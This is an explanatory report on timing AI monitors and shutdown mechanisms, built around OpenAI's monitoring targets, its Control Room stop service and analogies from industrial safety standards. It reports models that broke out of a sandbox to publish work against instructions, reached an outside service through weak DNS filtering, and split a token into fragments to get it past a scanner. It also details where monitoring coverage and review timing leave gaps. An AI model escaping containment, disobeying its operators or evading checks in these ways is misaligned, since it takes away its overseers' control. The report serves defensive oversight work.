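# Verifying how fast AI monitors and shutdown mechanisms respond without re-testing every deployment

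## What is timed, from the triggering event to the stop

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It writes and runs code, opens web pages, moves files and uses the passwords and keys its operator has given it, sometimes for hours or days without a person watching. A *monitor* is software that watches the agent and raises an alert or orders a stop. The monitor is often an AI model itself, and the model it watches is called the *monitored model*. An *interlock* is a device or rule that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds, like the switch that keeps a factory press from closing while its guard is open. The *shutdown mechanism* carries out the stop by ending processes, withdrawing credentials, or cutting the network or the power.

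There is no single off switch for the strongest AI systems. They run across many machines at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, so companies combine several kinds of stop. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. At the most restrictive end, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should not run without a valid authorisation.

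Monitors and shutdown mechanisms help only if they work fast enough. A monitor that detects a data theft ten minutes after the last file has left is too late to stop it and can only record it. So an operator needs to know how much time passes between the bad act and the effective stop, and the obvious way to find out is to run a test.

Timing the full response of a live deployment takes a lot of work. Someone has to stage misbehaviour in a system that is doing real work, let the alert reach staff who do not know it is a drill, and keep timing until the last process stops. An operator may run one model in many deployments, each with its own tools, permissions and on-call staff, and a new model can arrive before the tests of the old one are finished. OpenAI already evaluates both models and safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use and again before outside release, and its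 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements delay its releases. Timing the shared parts once and reusing the result would reduce the testing needed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put a central stop in the layer that serves model output because that layer has a few uniform code paths, while research code is decentralised and changes often. This shows that the serving layer is the part of the path likely to stay the same from one deployment to the next, but it does not prove that one measurement covers every deployment.

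### Where the clock starts and where it stops

*Response time* is the time from the event that should trigger a stop to the moment the system can do no further harm. The nuclear industry defines it similarly, as the time from a measured quantity crossing its limit to the safety equipment doing its job. The start is easier to identify in a reactor, because a pressure crosses a set value at a definite instant. For an AI agent, it takes some thought to define both the start and the end.

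An incident described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how hard it can be to choose when timing starts and stops. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model followed the benchmark's own instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network, and then posted its work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. A monitor had up to an hour to act if the triggering event is the first attempt to get around the sandbox, but almost no time if it is the upload. The end point is also unclear, because OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already read it and went on to use the method.

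Anyone measuring a response time has to write down the start and end points beforehand. The sensible starting point is the earliest act at which the operator would have wanted a stop, even if the monitor could not yet have recognised it. Timing from the monitor's first reaction would leave out the delay before it and make a slow monitor look faster than it is.

Operating-system engineers use the term *interrupt latency* for the time between a hardware signal and the first instruction of the routine that handles it, usually a matter of microseconds. Response time also includes the handling and ends only when it has worked. The two differed widely in an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup service, to reach an outside chatbot from its sandbox. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos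 cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, there was confusion over whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The equivalent of interrupt latency was three minutes, while the response time was around two and three-quarter hours, if the 15 minutes count from the first lookup.

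A *detection rate* measures how many bad acts a monitor notices, not how quickly it notices them. Axios reports figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only 8 every time. The 20 missed attacks have no response time, or an infinite one. The average response time for the caught attacks could look excellent even though half the attacks went undetected, so a response time is worth very little without a detection rate.

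### The segments

A *segment* is one part of the path from event to stop, with a start and an end that someone can time. For an AI agent the path divides like this:

| Segment | Starts when | Ends when | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | the agent acts | a record exists that the monitor can read | what the logs cover, and whether they show an action at its start or only on completion |
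| Scoring | the record exists | the monitor has produced a score | how often the monitor runs and how much it has to read |
| Escalation | the score crosses a threshold | an alert reaches the person or rule that decides | number of review stages, queues, spare computing power |
| Judgement | the alert arrives | a person or rule orders a stop | staffing, authority to stop work, quality of the evidence |
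| Spread of the order | the order goes out | no component accepts new work from the agent | number of machines, stored permissions, broken connections |
| Running actions | components refuse new work | the last action already under way has ended | the longest action, and whether anything can break it off |
| Credentials | the order goes out | every key and token of the agent has stopped working | token lifetimes, and how often outside services check for withdrawn keys |

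The withdrawal of credentials can run alongside the rest of the stopping work, so the total is not quite a plain sum:

response time = recording + scoring + escalation + judgement + the longer of (spread of the order + running actions) and (credentials)

Applying the same formula to the maximum time for each segment gives a maximum for the whole response, but only if every segment has one. Typical values can't fill the gap, because adding them gives at best a typical total, and the harmful case may well be atypical.

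Recording an agent's actions is often harder than it looks. In a test after OpenAI had improved its safeguards, its long-running model started a second coding session inside the first. A log that covers only the outer session could show the command that started the inner one but nothing that followed. This is one reason to use evidence beyond the agent's own transcript, although each extra source has its own delay. For sensitive work, OpenAI's last review stage now compares the transcript with network logs and other system data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

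Scoring time depends more on how long a record waits for the monitor than on how fast the monitor computes. A detector that runs at every token (the fragment of text a model emits at each step) adds almost no wait, but a reviewer that reads a turn only after the agent finishes it can add a delay of up to the whole turn, which can be long.

A rule can make the judgement at once, or a person may have to read, understand and decide. In the September case, this segment took most of the two and a half hours because of uncertainty about whether to stop, so faster hardware would not have shortened it.

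At the end of the path, a stop can look complete when it isn't, because cutting off an agent's model output does not stop what it has already started. A script the agent launched five minutes earlier will keep copying files on its own. Credentials can also remain usable after a stop. The long-running model at OpenAI once got an access token past a scanner by splitting it into two disguised fragments and rebuilding it while its program ran. If an agent had left a copy of such a token on another machine, ending the agent's process would leave the token working until it expired or someone revoked it.

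### OpenAI's targets of August 2026

OpenAI has published more figures for this path than most developers, so its set-up is a useful worked example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, a few weeks after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously monitored its models, including its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but it focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools.

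The new arrangement starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal activity at every sampled token. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case escalates. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

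A run stops unless staff prove that nothing is wrong. At least on paper, this eliminates the judgement segment.

Together the targets allow up to 60 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* merges the two periods, so a reader could think the total is half an hour, but OpenAI's text sets one period for the alert and another for the staff. The 60 minutes cover only the middle of the path. OpenAI gives no figure for recording, or for the time between the behaviour and the moment it surfaces. It is also unclear what "surfaced" means. If it means that a classifier has fired, the first half hour includes the investigators' work. If it means that an investigator has reached a finding, that work adds to the 60 minutes. For the final stage, the August post gives no figure for how long the pause order takes to spread, for actions already under way or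 for credentials.

These are also targets. OpenAI "aims" to alert and "expects" its teams to pause, and it published no measurements of how often either happens in time. Using 60 minutes as the response time in a safety argument would treat an intention as a test result and leave out most of the segments.

The coverage is broad, though. In August, the rule applied to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involved tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It also applied to all tool use by Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in every internal deployment that used tools.

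OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run models and produce output. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute that covers. The overhead helps to explain the staged design, in which detectors that need little compute can screen everything and investigators that need much more handle only the cases the detectors pass on. A case can also wait at each hand-over between stages.

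NDTV Profit summarises a later OpenAI post, dated 29 October, that describes four layers, from the classifiers to an investigation with outside evidence. High-priority security alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and some critical alerts automatically pause the work during the investigation. For those alerts, the judgement segment lasts only as long as a rule takes to run. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system and got an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, though this was the company's own simulation.

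The new gap affects the runs that matter most. Frontier reinforcement learning and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to an AI reviewer. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. For these uses, the every-token check of August therefore does not come first, and a bad act can wait as long as a turn for review. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, but a bad act just after one check could still wait 30 minutes for the next. With the typical 15 minutes for the page and the August allowance of 30 minutes for the staff, about 75 minutes could pass before anyone orders a pause, not counting the time the reviewer and the investigator need. This figure is rough, and it is not a maximum because the 15 minutes is only typical.

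A figure for how long a stop order takes to spread has been available since 9 November, when OpenAI presented Control Room, a central service that registers every model workload in its research infrastructure. Each job receives an identifier and sends it with every request for model output. The engine that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has terminated the job. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests, so it is an interlock as well as a shutdown mechanism. Diario TI gives the maximum delay as 35 seconds, which comes from a cache of permissions that OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests.

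The 35-second figure is far better than the August ones because it is a stated maximum with a known cause and a defined start and end. But the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, and OpenAI has given no figure for how long an order takes to get there from a monitor or a person. They end when the job can get no more model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after that, and it found no independent test results. There is still no figure for how long it takes to stop running actions or revoke credentials.

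### Approval before an action, review after it

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts first and the monitor checks afterwards, but the check can also come first. Many assistants block forbidden actions outright and ask the user's permission for sensitive ones, which wait until the user answers. If the check recognises the danger and the agent cannot bypass it, the response time hardly matters for that action, because a slow check only delays the user and the harm cannot happen before the check finishes.

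That proviso matters a great deal, because OpenAI's model with the split token got past this kind of check when no single step contained a complete token for the scanner to find. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is no longer enough for agents that work for days, and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. Such a monitor can recognise a plan spread over twenty harmless-looking steps, but perhaps only after many of those steps have happened.

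Review after the fact also lets work continue during the review. In training, OpenAI lets the run continue during investigations. It also leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a sample, so that the model does not learn to hide its misconduct. For developers who use its models, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but still advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. This combination is right because an irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a file, should require approval, since stopping the agent afterwards cannot undo it. Harm that builds up slowly allows time for review, but the review is useful only if the response comes soon enough to limit the harm.

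Which arrangement a deployment has may depend on small technical details. According to the same guide, automatic stopping depends on which of OpenAI's interfaces a request goes through and how the customer's software preserves the context of a conversation. With some methods, such as stored reasoning, the system can recognise that a request continues a stopped conversation and block it. Two customers can therefore run the same model under the same monitor and have different stops. Staffing also differs. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases from outside deployments to its own reviewers. Where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation for the user to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. For those customers, the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff does not apply, and the judgement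 segment lasts as long as their own people take to answer.

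## Setting the time limit

Whether a response time of 75 minutes is good enough depends on how fast the agent can do harm. The *time limit* is the longest response time that still prevents that harm. In older industries, engineers calculate this limit from the hazard before they choose any equipment. If an operator instead times the monitor first and uses the result as the requirement, the monitor will always pass, even if it is too slow to prevent the harm.

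### Process plants

In a chemical plant, a *safety instrumented function* is a sensor, a logic unit and usually a valve that together bring the process to a safe state. IEC 61511, the international standard for such functions, requires each one to do this within the *process safety time*. This is the period between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, not on how fast the safety function responds.

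The safety function can't use all of this period. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, explains why in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, using the example of a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The process safety time starts when the pump stops. But coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor warms through its normal range, and the heat has to pass through the metal sleeve around the sensor. Minutes can pass before the sensor's reading reaches the *trip point*, the value at which the safety function acts. The safety function can use only the time between then and the rupture of the vessel. Marszal calls this the *maximum equipment response time*, and he expected the next edition of the standard to put it into the requirement. The set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) began selling in February still contains the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment, so the requirement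 still uses the older term.

Engineers have got round the problem in different ways. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) keeps the name "process safety time" but measures it from the trip point, while PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives this shorter period its own name. A figure labelled "process safety time" may therefore mean either period. Anyone who compares a limit that starts at the pump failure with a response time that starts at the trip point will overestimate by minutes how long the equipment has to respond. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent, so the time limit and the response time have to start at the same act by the agent.

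Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give a simple formula for a first estimate, with the clock starting at the alarm's set point:

time limit = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the set point) ÷ rate of change

One of their examples is a distillation column with a trip point of 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure and a design limit of 5.3 bar, which leaves 4.4 bar between them. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute (an invented rate), the time limit would be just under nine minutes. They use the design limit because the exact pressure at which a vessel would fail is uncertain. Pressure also rarely rises at a constant rate, so they check the estimate by simulating the plant, in this case with the valve at the top of the column shut. The definition from EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* includes a note that the safety system should respond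 quickly enough under worst-case conditions, which rules out using a typical rate of change.

Akintoye and Harrow then asked whether an alarm to a human operator would be enough. An industry guideline recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. They simulated an overheating compressor, the over-pressured column and a column running empty at the bottom. All three left well under 20 minutes, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection in these cases. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes, about the same as the guideline's figure. Judging an AI agent's transcript differs from reading a pressure gauge, but it seems unlikely to be quicker, so a harm with a limit of ten minutes probably needs an automatic stop.

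Once engineers have the limit, they divide it among the components. Marszal insists on this because the valve's supplier needs to know how fast the valve must move and can't work that out from the total for the whole function. Kenexis normally specifies 10 seconds for each safety function. It allots one second to the sensor, one to the logic unit and eight to the valve, because a valve closes at roughly an inch per second.

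The time limit has to leave some margin for wear. A common rule of thumb sets the response time at no more than half the process safety time. Dearden objects that this doesn't account for the type of equipment or how long it will be in service. Over ten years, the rule amounts to assuming that equipment slows by about 7% a year, compounded. He suggests 0.5% for parts that hardly slow, such as logic units, and 2% for sensors and valves in clean service. Applied to the 10 seconds above, his figures give about 12 seconds after ten years, so a limit a little over 12 seconds would be enough, where the rule of thumb requires 20. Software doesn't wear out, but it slows abruptly when somebody adds a cache or a review stage, so a yearly percentage is a poor way to allow for the delay.

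### Cars

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, has a similar limit called the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to study notes on the standard by nvdungx, engineers take the shortest interval across all hazardous events, assuming that no safety mechanism acts.

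Suppose a fault makes a stationary car pull away at 2 metres per second squared. The car would hit a wall four metres ahead after two seconds, but a pedestrian one metre ahead after only one, so the limit is one second. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) applies this kind of kinematics to commercial trucks.

The car's safety mechanisms have that one second in total to notice the fault (the standard's *fault detection time interval*) and reach a safe state (its *fault reaction time interval*). If a self-test runs every 0.3 seconds, a fault that occurs just after one test goes undetected for 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.7 seconds to cut the power and brake. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes an equivalent rule from IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511: the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time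 to reach a safe state must be less than the process time. In AI monitoring, a reviewer that runs every 30 minutes therefore cannot meet a 20-minute limit, however fast the shutdown mechanism is.

The manufacturer largely decides how to split the interval. ISO 26262 calls for an appropriate split but gives very little guidance on making one, as *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out.

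The end of the interval is harder to determine than the start. Engineers can record exactly when they inject a fault, but Jones and colleagues found that common practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility, traffic and road conditions. Stakeholders choose a threshold for each combination of fault and driving situation, and the shortest time from fault to threshold becomes the limit. Choosing the threshold still requires judgement, but the choice is now written down where others can dispute it. An operator of AI agents also has to decide when harm begins. In a data theft, that could be when the first record leaves the network, when a stranger opens it, or when so many have gone that the company has to notify its customers.

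### Machinery

Factory safety turns the calculation into a distance. A light curtain in front of a press sends a stop signal when a hand passes through it, and the press must have stopped before the hand arrives. ISO 13855 gives the distance needed between the curtain and the danger point. In its simplest form:

distance = approach speed × total response time + supplement

The response time is the curtain's reaction time plus the time the press takes to stop. If these add up to 0.2 seconds and the hand moves at 2,000 mm per second, the hand travels 400 mm before the press stops. The curtain therefore has to stand at least 400 mm plus the supplement away from the press.

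The third edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024 (ISO, 2024), changed the notation. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where S is the separation distance, K the approach speed, T the response time and Z any further supplements. DDS replaces the older C. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, it depends on whether a person could reach over, through or under the protective field.

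The formula also gives a time limit when the distance is fixed. Suppose a factory only has room to put the curtain 450 mm from the press, and the supplements take up 150 mm. A hand travels the remaining 300 mm in 0.15 seconds, so the press must stop within that time. The same press and curtain, which were safe at the first site with a response time of 0.2 seconds, would be unsafe here.

### Harm that grows until the stop

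A hand is either in the press or not. Much of the harm that software can do builds up instead, a trade or a deleted file at a time, and then the response time decides how much of it happens:

harm done before the stop = harm rate × response time

On 1 August 2012, for example, a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million. According to the US markets regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server kept sending orders without regard to how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

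That is about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If Knight had been willing to lose at most $10 million, its time limit would have been just under a minute.

A time limit based on the average rate of harm is too long if the rate rises during the incident. Knight Capital's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this triggered the old function on those servers too and increased the rate of harm. A safe limit has to be based on the highest rate the system can reach, including while people are trying to repair it.

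Knight's position limit gives an even shorter time. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that would block orders. By the end, the net positions came to $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. Together they grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in about one second. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading. The firm also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Even with a perfect tool, staff would have been far too slow to act within one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

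There had also been a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named an error in the order router, and the market did not open until 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. If the first e-mail had triggered a stop, the firm would have had 89 minutes before the losses began. That lead time belongs in the calculation:

time limit = time from the triggering event to the first harm + (tolerable harm ÷ harm rate)

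If the tolerable loss is $10 million, the limit is about 90 minutes from the first e-mail, or one minute from the first bad trade. Knight needed either a monitor that recognised the e-mail as a warning or a much faster one that watched the trades.

### An agent whose actions are partly irreversible

In *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, Pan applies the same arithmetic to AI agents. An agent that makes 50 paid calls a second at five cents each costs $2.50 for every second it keeps running. Pan also shows how a stop can be slow even when every component has a reasonable setting. A typical off switch is an entry in a configuration service. Copying the entry to other regions takes one to three seconds, a web cache may hold the old value for 60 seconds, and each program may check for changes only once a minute. Together, these delays can exceed two minutes. Pan counts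 from the decision to stop, so this total excludes the time needed to notice and judge the problem.

A time limit is easy to set when the harm is financial, because a firm can add up its losses and compare them with a budget. In an invented example, a customer-service agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. It searches the customer database for 10 minutes, then every minute alters 200 records and e-mails 20 others to an outside address. The company would accept a day spent restoring altered records from backups, which is enough time to restore up to 10,000. It cannot recall an e-mail, and it decides to accept at most 100 disclosed records.

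The two harms give different limits. For the altered records, the limit is 10 minutes of searching plus 50 minutes (10,000 ÷ 200), or one hour. For the disclosed records, it is 10 minutes plus 5 minutes (100 ÷ 20), or 15 minutes. The shorter limit applies, as with the car. If the response took 75 minutes, 1,300 records would be disclosed.

Small changes to the agent's permissions can invalidate this result. If the agent can also delete the backups, altering a record becomes irreversible and the one-hour limit no longer holds. If it can attach the whole database to one e-mail, that e-mail does all the damage at once, so the harm rate can't be used to set a limit. The monitor then has only the 10 minutes the agent spends searching, or no time at all if the agent already knows where the data is. No monitor is fast enough in that case, so someone has to approve the e-mail before it is sent.

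The figure of 100 records reflects somebody's decision about how much disclosure the company could tolerate, not an engineering result. Knight would likewise have had to decide how large a loss it could tolerate. Operators may be reluctant to write such a number down because it looks like permission to cause harm. But without it, they have no time limit and can't judge whether a measured response time is fast enough.

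### What the rules say about time

Financial regulators have gone further than most in setting time limits in seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Article 12 requires a kill function, a means of cancelling the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. After an alert, the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible". It must also test its communication channels, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency. The regulation therefore sets a numerical limit for detection but not for reaction. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, which the firm could have survived, but its losses over the rest of the 45 minutes would have depended on how quickly it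 acted after the alert.

Exchanges and other trading venues have the same five seconds for their alerts. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also requires them to operate throttling limits, which cap the flow of orders. A cap lowers the harm rate and so lengthens the time limit. It also replaces a guess about the worst rate with a known maximum, provided the algorithm cannot bypass it.

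The EU AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems but sets no time limit in seconds. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A limit in seconds would most naturally appear in the harmonised standards, the technical documents that give the Act's duties their detail. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Kill Switch Act also sets no limit in seconds.

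A single time limit set in law would fit badly because Article 14 covers systems as different as a tool that ranks job applicants and a safety component in a machine. A five-second limit would be much stricter than necessary for the first and could be far too slow for the second. It would be more useful to require a limit to be derived for each use and written down, along with evidence that the stop meets it.

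### One monitor, several limits

An operator with many agents would like to time the monitor and shutdown mechanism once and use the result for every deployment. Suppose the measured response time is 12 minutes and is the same in four deployments. The figures below are invented, and the first row describes the customer-service agent discussed above.

| Deployment | Time before first harm | Tolerable harm ÷ harm rate | Time limit | Are 12 minutes enough? |
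|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | 10 min | 100 records ÷ 20 per min | 15 min | yes |
| Same agent with a faster mail service | 10 min | 100 records ÷ 100 per min | 11 min | no |
| Agent that pays invoices | none | $5,000 ÷ $2,500 per min | 2 min | no |
| Agent that edits an internal wiki with backups | none | 3,000 pages ÷ 10 per min | 5 hours | yes |

The second row is the most worrying. Another department has bought a faster mail service, so the stop now comes a minute too late, even though the model, the monitor and the shutdown mechanism are unchanged and every earlier measurement is still correct.

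The operator could hold every deployment to the strictest limit, in this case two minutes. That is simple and safe, but the wiki team would have to provide a faster response than it needs. The next deployment might also need a limit of 30 seconds, and the common limit would then be too long.

Kenexis has a more practical way of handling its standard 10 seconds. Engineers record the general figure, then confirm that the equipment for each safety function can meet it. If it can't, as with a 30-inch valve that may need 30 seconds to close, they record an exception and check that the process at that point in the plant can tolerate a 32-second response from the whole function. An AI operator can do the same with a reused response time by comparing it with each deployment's limit, and repeating the comparison whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new permission or a faster connection. This takes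 some arithmetic and a list of what the agent can do, which is far less work than staging another incident.

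## Making the first measurement

An operator can check whether a deployment stops within its time limit only after someone has timed a stop. The first timing needs particular care because operators may reuse the result for later deployments, along with any mistake in it.

### Staging a bad act

A well-behaved model may never misbehave during a test, so the testers script the misbehavior themselves. They replace the model's output with a prepared series of commands, perhaps copied from an old incident, and run it through the agent's real tools, permissions and logs. The commands steal decoy records and send them to an outside mailbox that belongs to the operator, while someone stands by to end the test by hand. The testers don't warn the on-call staff, because people respond faster to an alert they expect.

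Here is one invented run with the customer-service agent, which had a limit of 15 minutes:

| Clock | Event | Segment that ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent makes the first search that the malicious instruction asks for | | |
| 14:00:02 | The search appears in the log | recording | 2 s |
| 14:04:10 | The monitor produces a score above the threshold | scoring | 4 min 8 s |
| 14:04:40 | The alert reaches the person on call | escalation | 30 s |
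| 14:09:15 | That person orders a stop | judgement | 4 min 35 s |
| 14:09:50 | The last component starts refusing the agent's requests | spread of the order | 35 s |
| 14:11:20 | The last e-mail from a running script reaches the test mailbox | running actions | 1 min 30 s |
| 14:11:40 | A copied key works for the last time | credentials (from 14:09:15) | 2 min 25 s |

The response time is 11 minutes 40 seconds, from the first search to the last successful use of the key. Anyone watching only the agent would have thought it had stopped at 14:09:50. The testers detected the other 110 seconds only because they had set up a mailbox and a second machine outside the agent's environment. The second machine tries the copied key every second. It must keep trying for as long as any key can stay valid, even after a login is refused, because one server may have registered the withdrawal before the others.

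The times come from several machines, so their clocks have to agree. If the mailbox's clock is 20 seconds fast, the running actions appear to take 1 minute 50 seconds. Computers that synchronise over a network usually differ by milliseconds, which doesn't matter here but would spoil the timing of a detector that takes only four milliseconds. It helps to give each event a single timestamp, as in the table, because a fast clock in the middle of the path then lengthens one segment and shortens the next by the same amount, and only the first and last clocks affect the total.

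The wait in this run may have been short by luck, because it depends on when the monitor's next check is due. The testers can produce the longest wait by starting the bad act just after a check.

They also need to repeat the test under the heaviest load. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, timed a filter that Uber runs on the requests its agents receive and the answers they give. At 5 requests a second, 99% of the checks took no more than 76.77 milliseconds. At 50 a second, that limit rose by about a third, to 104.15 milliseconds. Human responders slow down far more, and a serious incident is likely to set off many alerts at once. If ten alerts arrive together and one responder needs five minutes for each, the last alert waits 45 minutes.

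In further runs, the testers make one part unavailable at a time: a server that runs the monitor, the connection to one group of machines, or the first person on call. If the shutdown never happens, they have to record a failure to stop rather than discard the run as a fault in the test set-up, because the same fault could occur in a real incident.

### One long test or several short ones

The time measured in an end-to-end test, like the one in the table, includes delays that nobody thought of. But each run occupies staff and a live deployment, so there will be few runs, and they are unlikely to include one in which the log, the monitor and the responder are all slow. The result also applies only to the deployment tested, because it depends on that deployment's tools and staff.

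Testing the segments separately takes less work. A team can send the monitor thousands of records overnight without paging anyone, and can reuse the result wherever the same monitor runs under the same conditions. But separate tests can miss delays in the hand-overs between segments. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that turns text into numbers and then classifies them. In one version, the two components together took 37.97 milliseconds. The same version took an average of 53.17 milliseconds when timed end to end, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 325.80 milliseconds, over eight times the component total.

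Segment tests can be sequential or overlapping. In sequential tests, the logging test might end when the log contains the record, and the monitor test might begin when the monitor receives it. Neither test measures the time the record waits in between. In overlapping tests, the logging test continues until the monitor receives the record, and the monitor test begins when the record enters the log. Both tests include the wait, so adding their results overestimates the total time.

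Adding the maximum for every segment gives a safe total, but it is usually too high because the segments are rarely all at their slowest together. For the total to be safe, each maximum must hold regardless of what the other segments are doing. Designers of real-time hardware call a related property *timing compositionality*. *MultiVic* (2025), which presents a processor for neural networks, relies on this property to derive a maximum for the whole chip from the maxima of its parts. It also fixes in advance when each core gets its data and starts computing. Few AI monitors have such a fixed schedule. A faster classifier may send cases to the investigator in bursts, creating a queue that the investigator's own test didn't include.

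Percentiles don't add up the same way. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of runs are at or below. Suppose two segments each take one minute in 96% of runs and 20 minutes in the other 4%. Each has a 95th percentile of one minute, and adding these gives two minutes. But if the slow runs occur independently, both segments are fast in only 92% of runs, so the 95th percentile of the total is 21 minutes.

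The sum of the 95th percentiles for the seven segments in the table may cover as few as 65% of cases, because each segment can be slow in a different 5% of cases. When delays vary smoothly and independently, the same sum can overestimate the 95th percentile of the total delay. To get a total that covers at least 95% of cases, an operator can divide the remaining 5% among the seven segments, about 0.7% each, and add their 99.3rd percentiles. This works however the delays are related, but establishing a 99.3rd percentile takes many more runs than establishing a 95th.

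### How many runs

Suppose an operator wants to show that at least 95% of stops take no more than 15 minutes. If the true share were lower, each run would have less than a 0.95 chance of staying within 15 minutes, and the chance that *n* independent runs all did so would be less than 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 59 runs, this comes to 4.8%. So if all 59 runs pass, either the claim is true or the operator has had the kind of luck that occurs less than one time in twenty. In general, if all *n* runs fall below a value, the confidence that a share *p* of all runs does so is:

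confidence = 1 − pⁿ

Solving this for *n* gives ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(p), rounded up:

| Share of runs below the value | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The result in the first row is a *95/95 bound*, which means we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of cases stay below it. Nuclear engineers often use this bound and call the calculation Wilks' formula. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the formula's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation. The formula needs no assumption about how the times are distributed. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2003) calculate the number of runs by treating the simulation program as a black box, and an operator can treat a monitor the same way.

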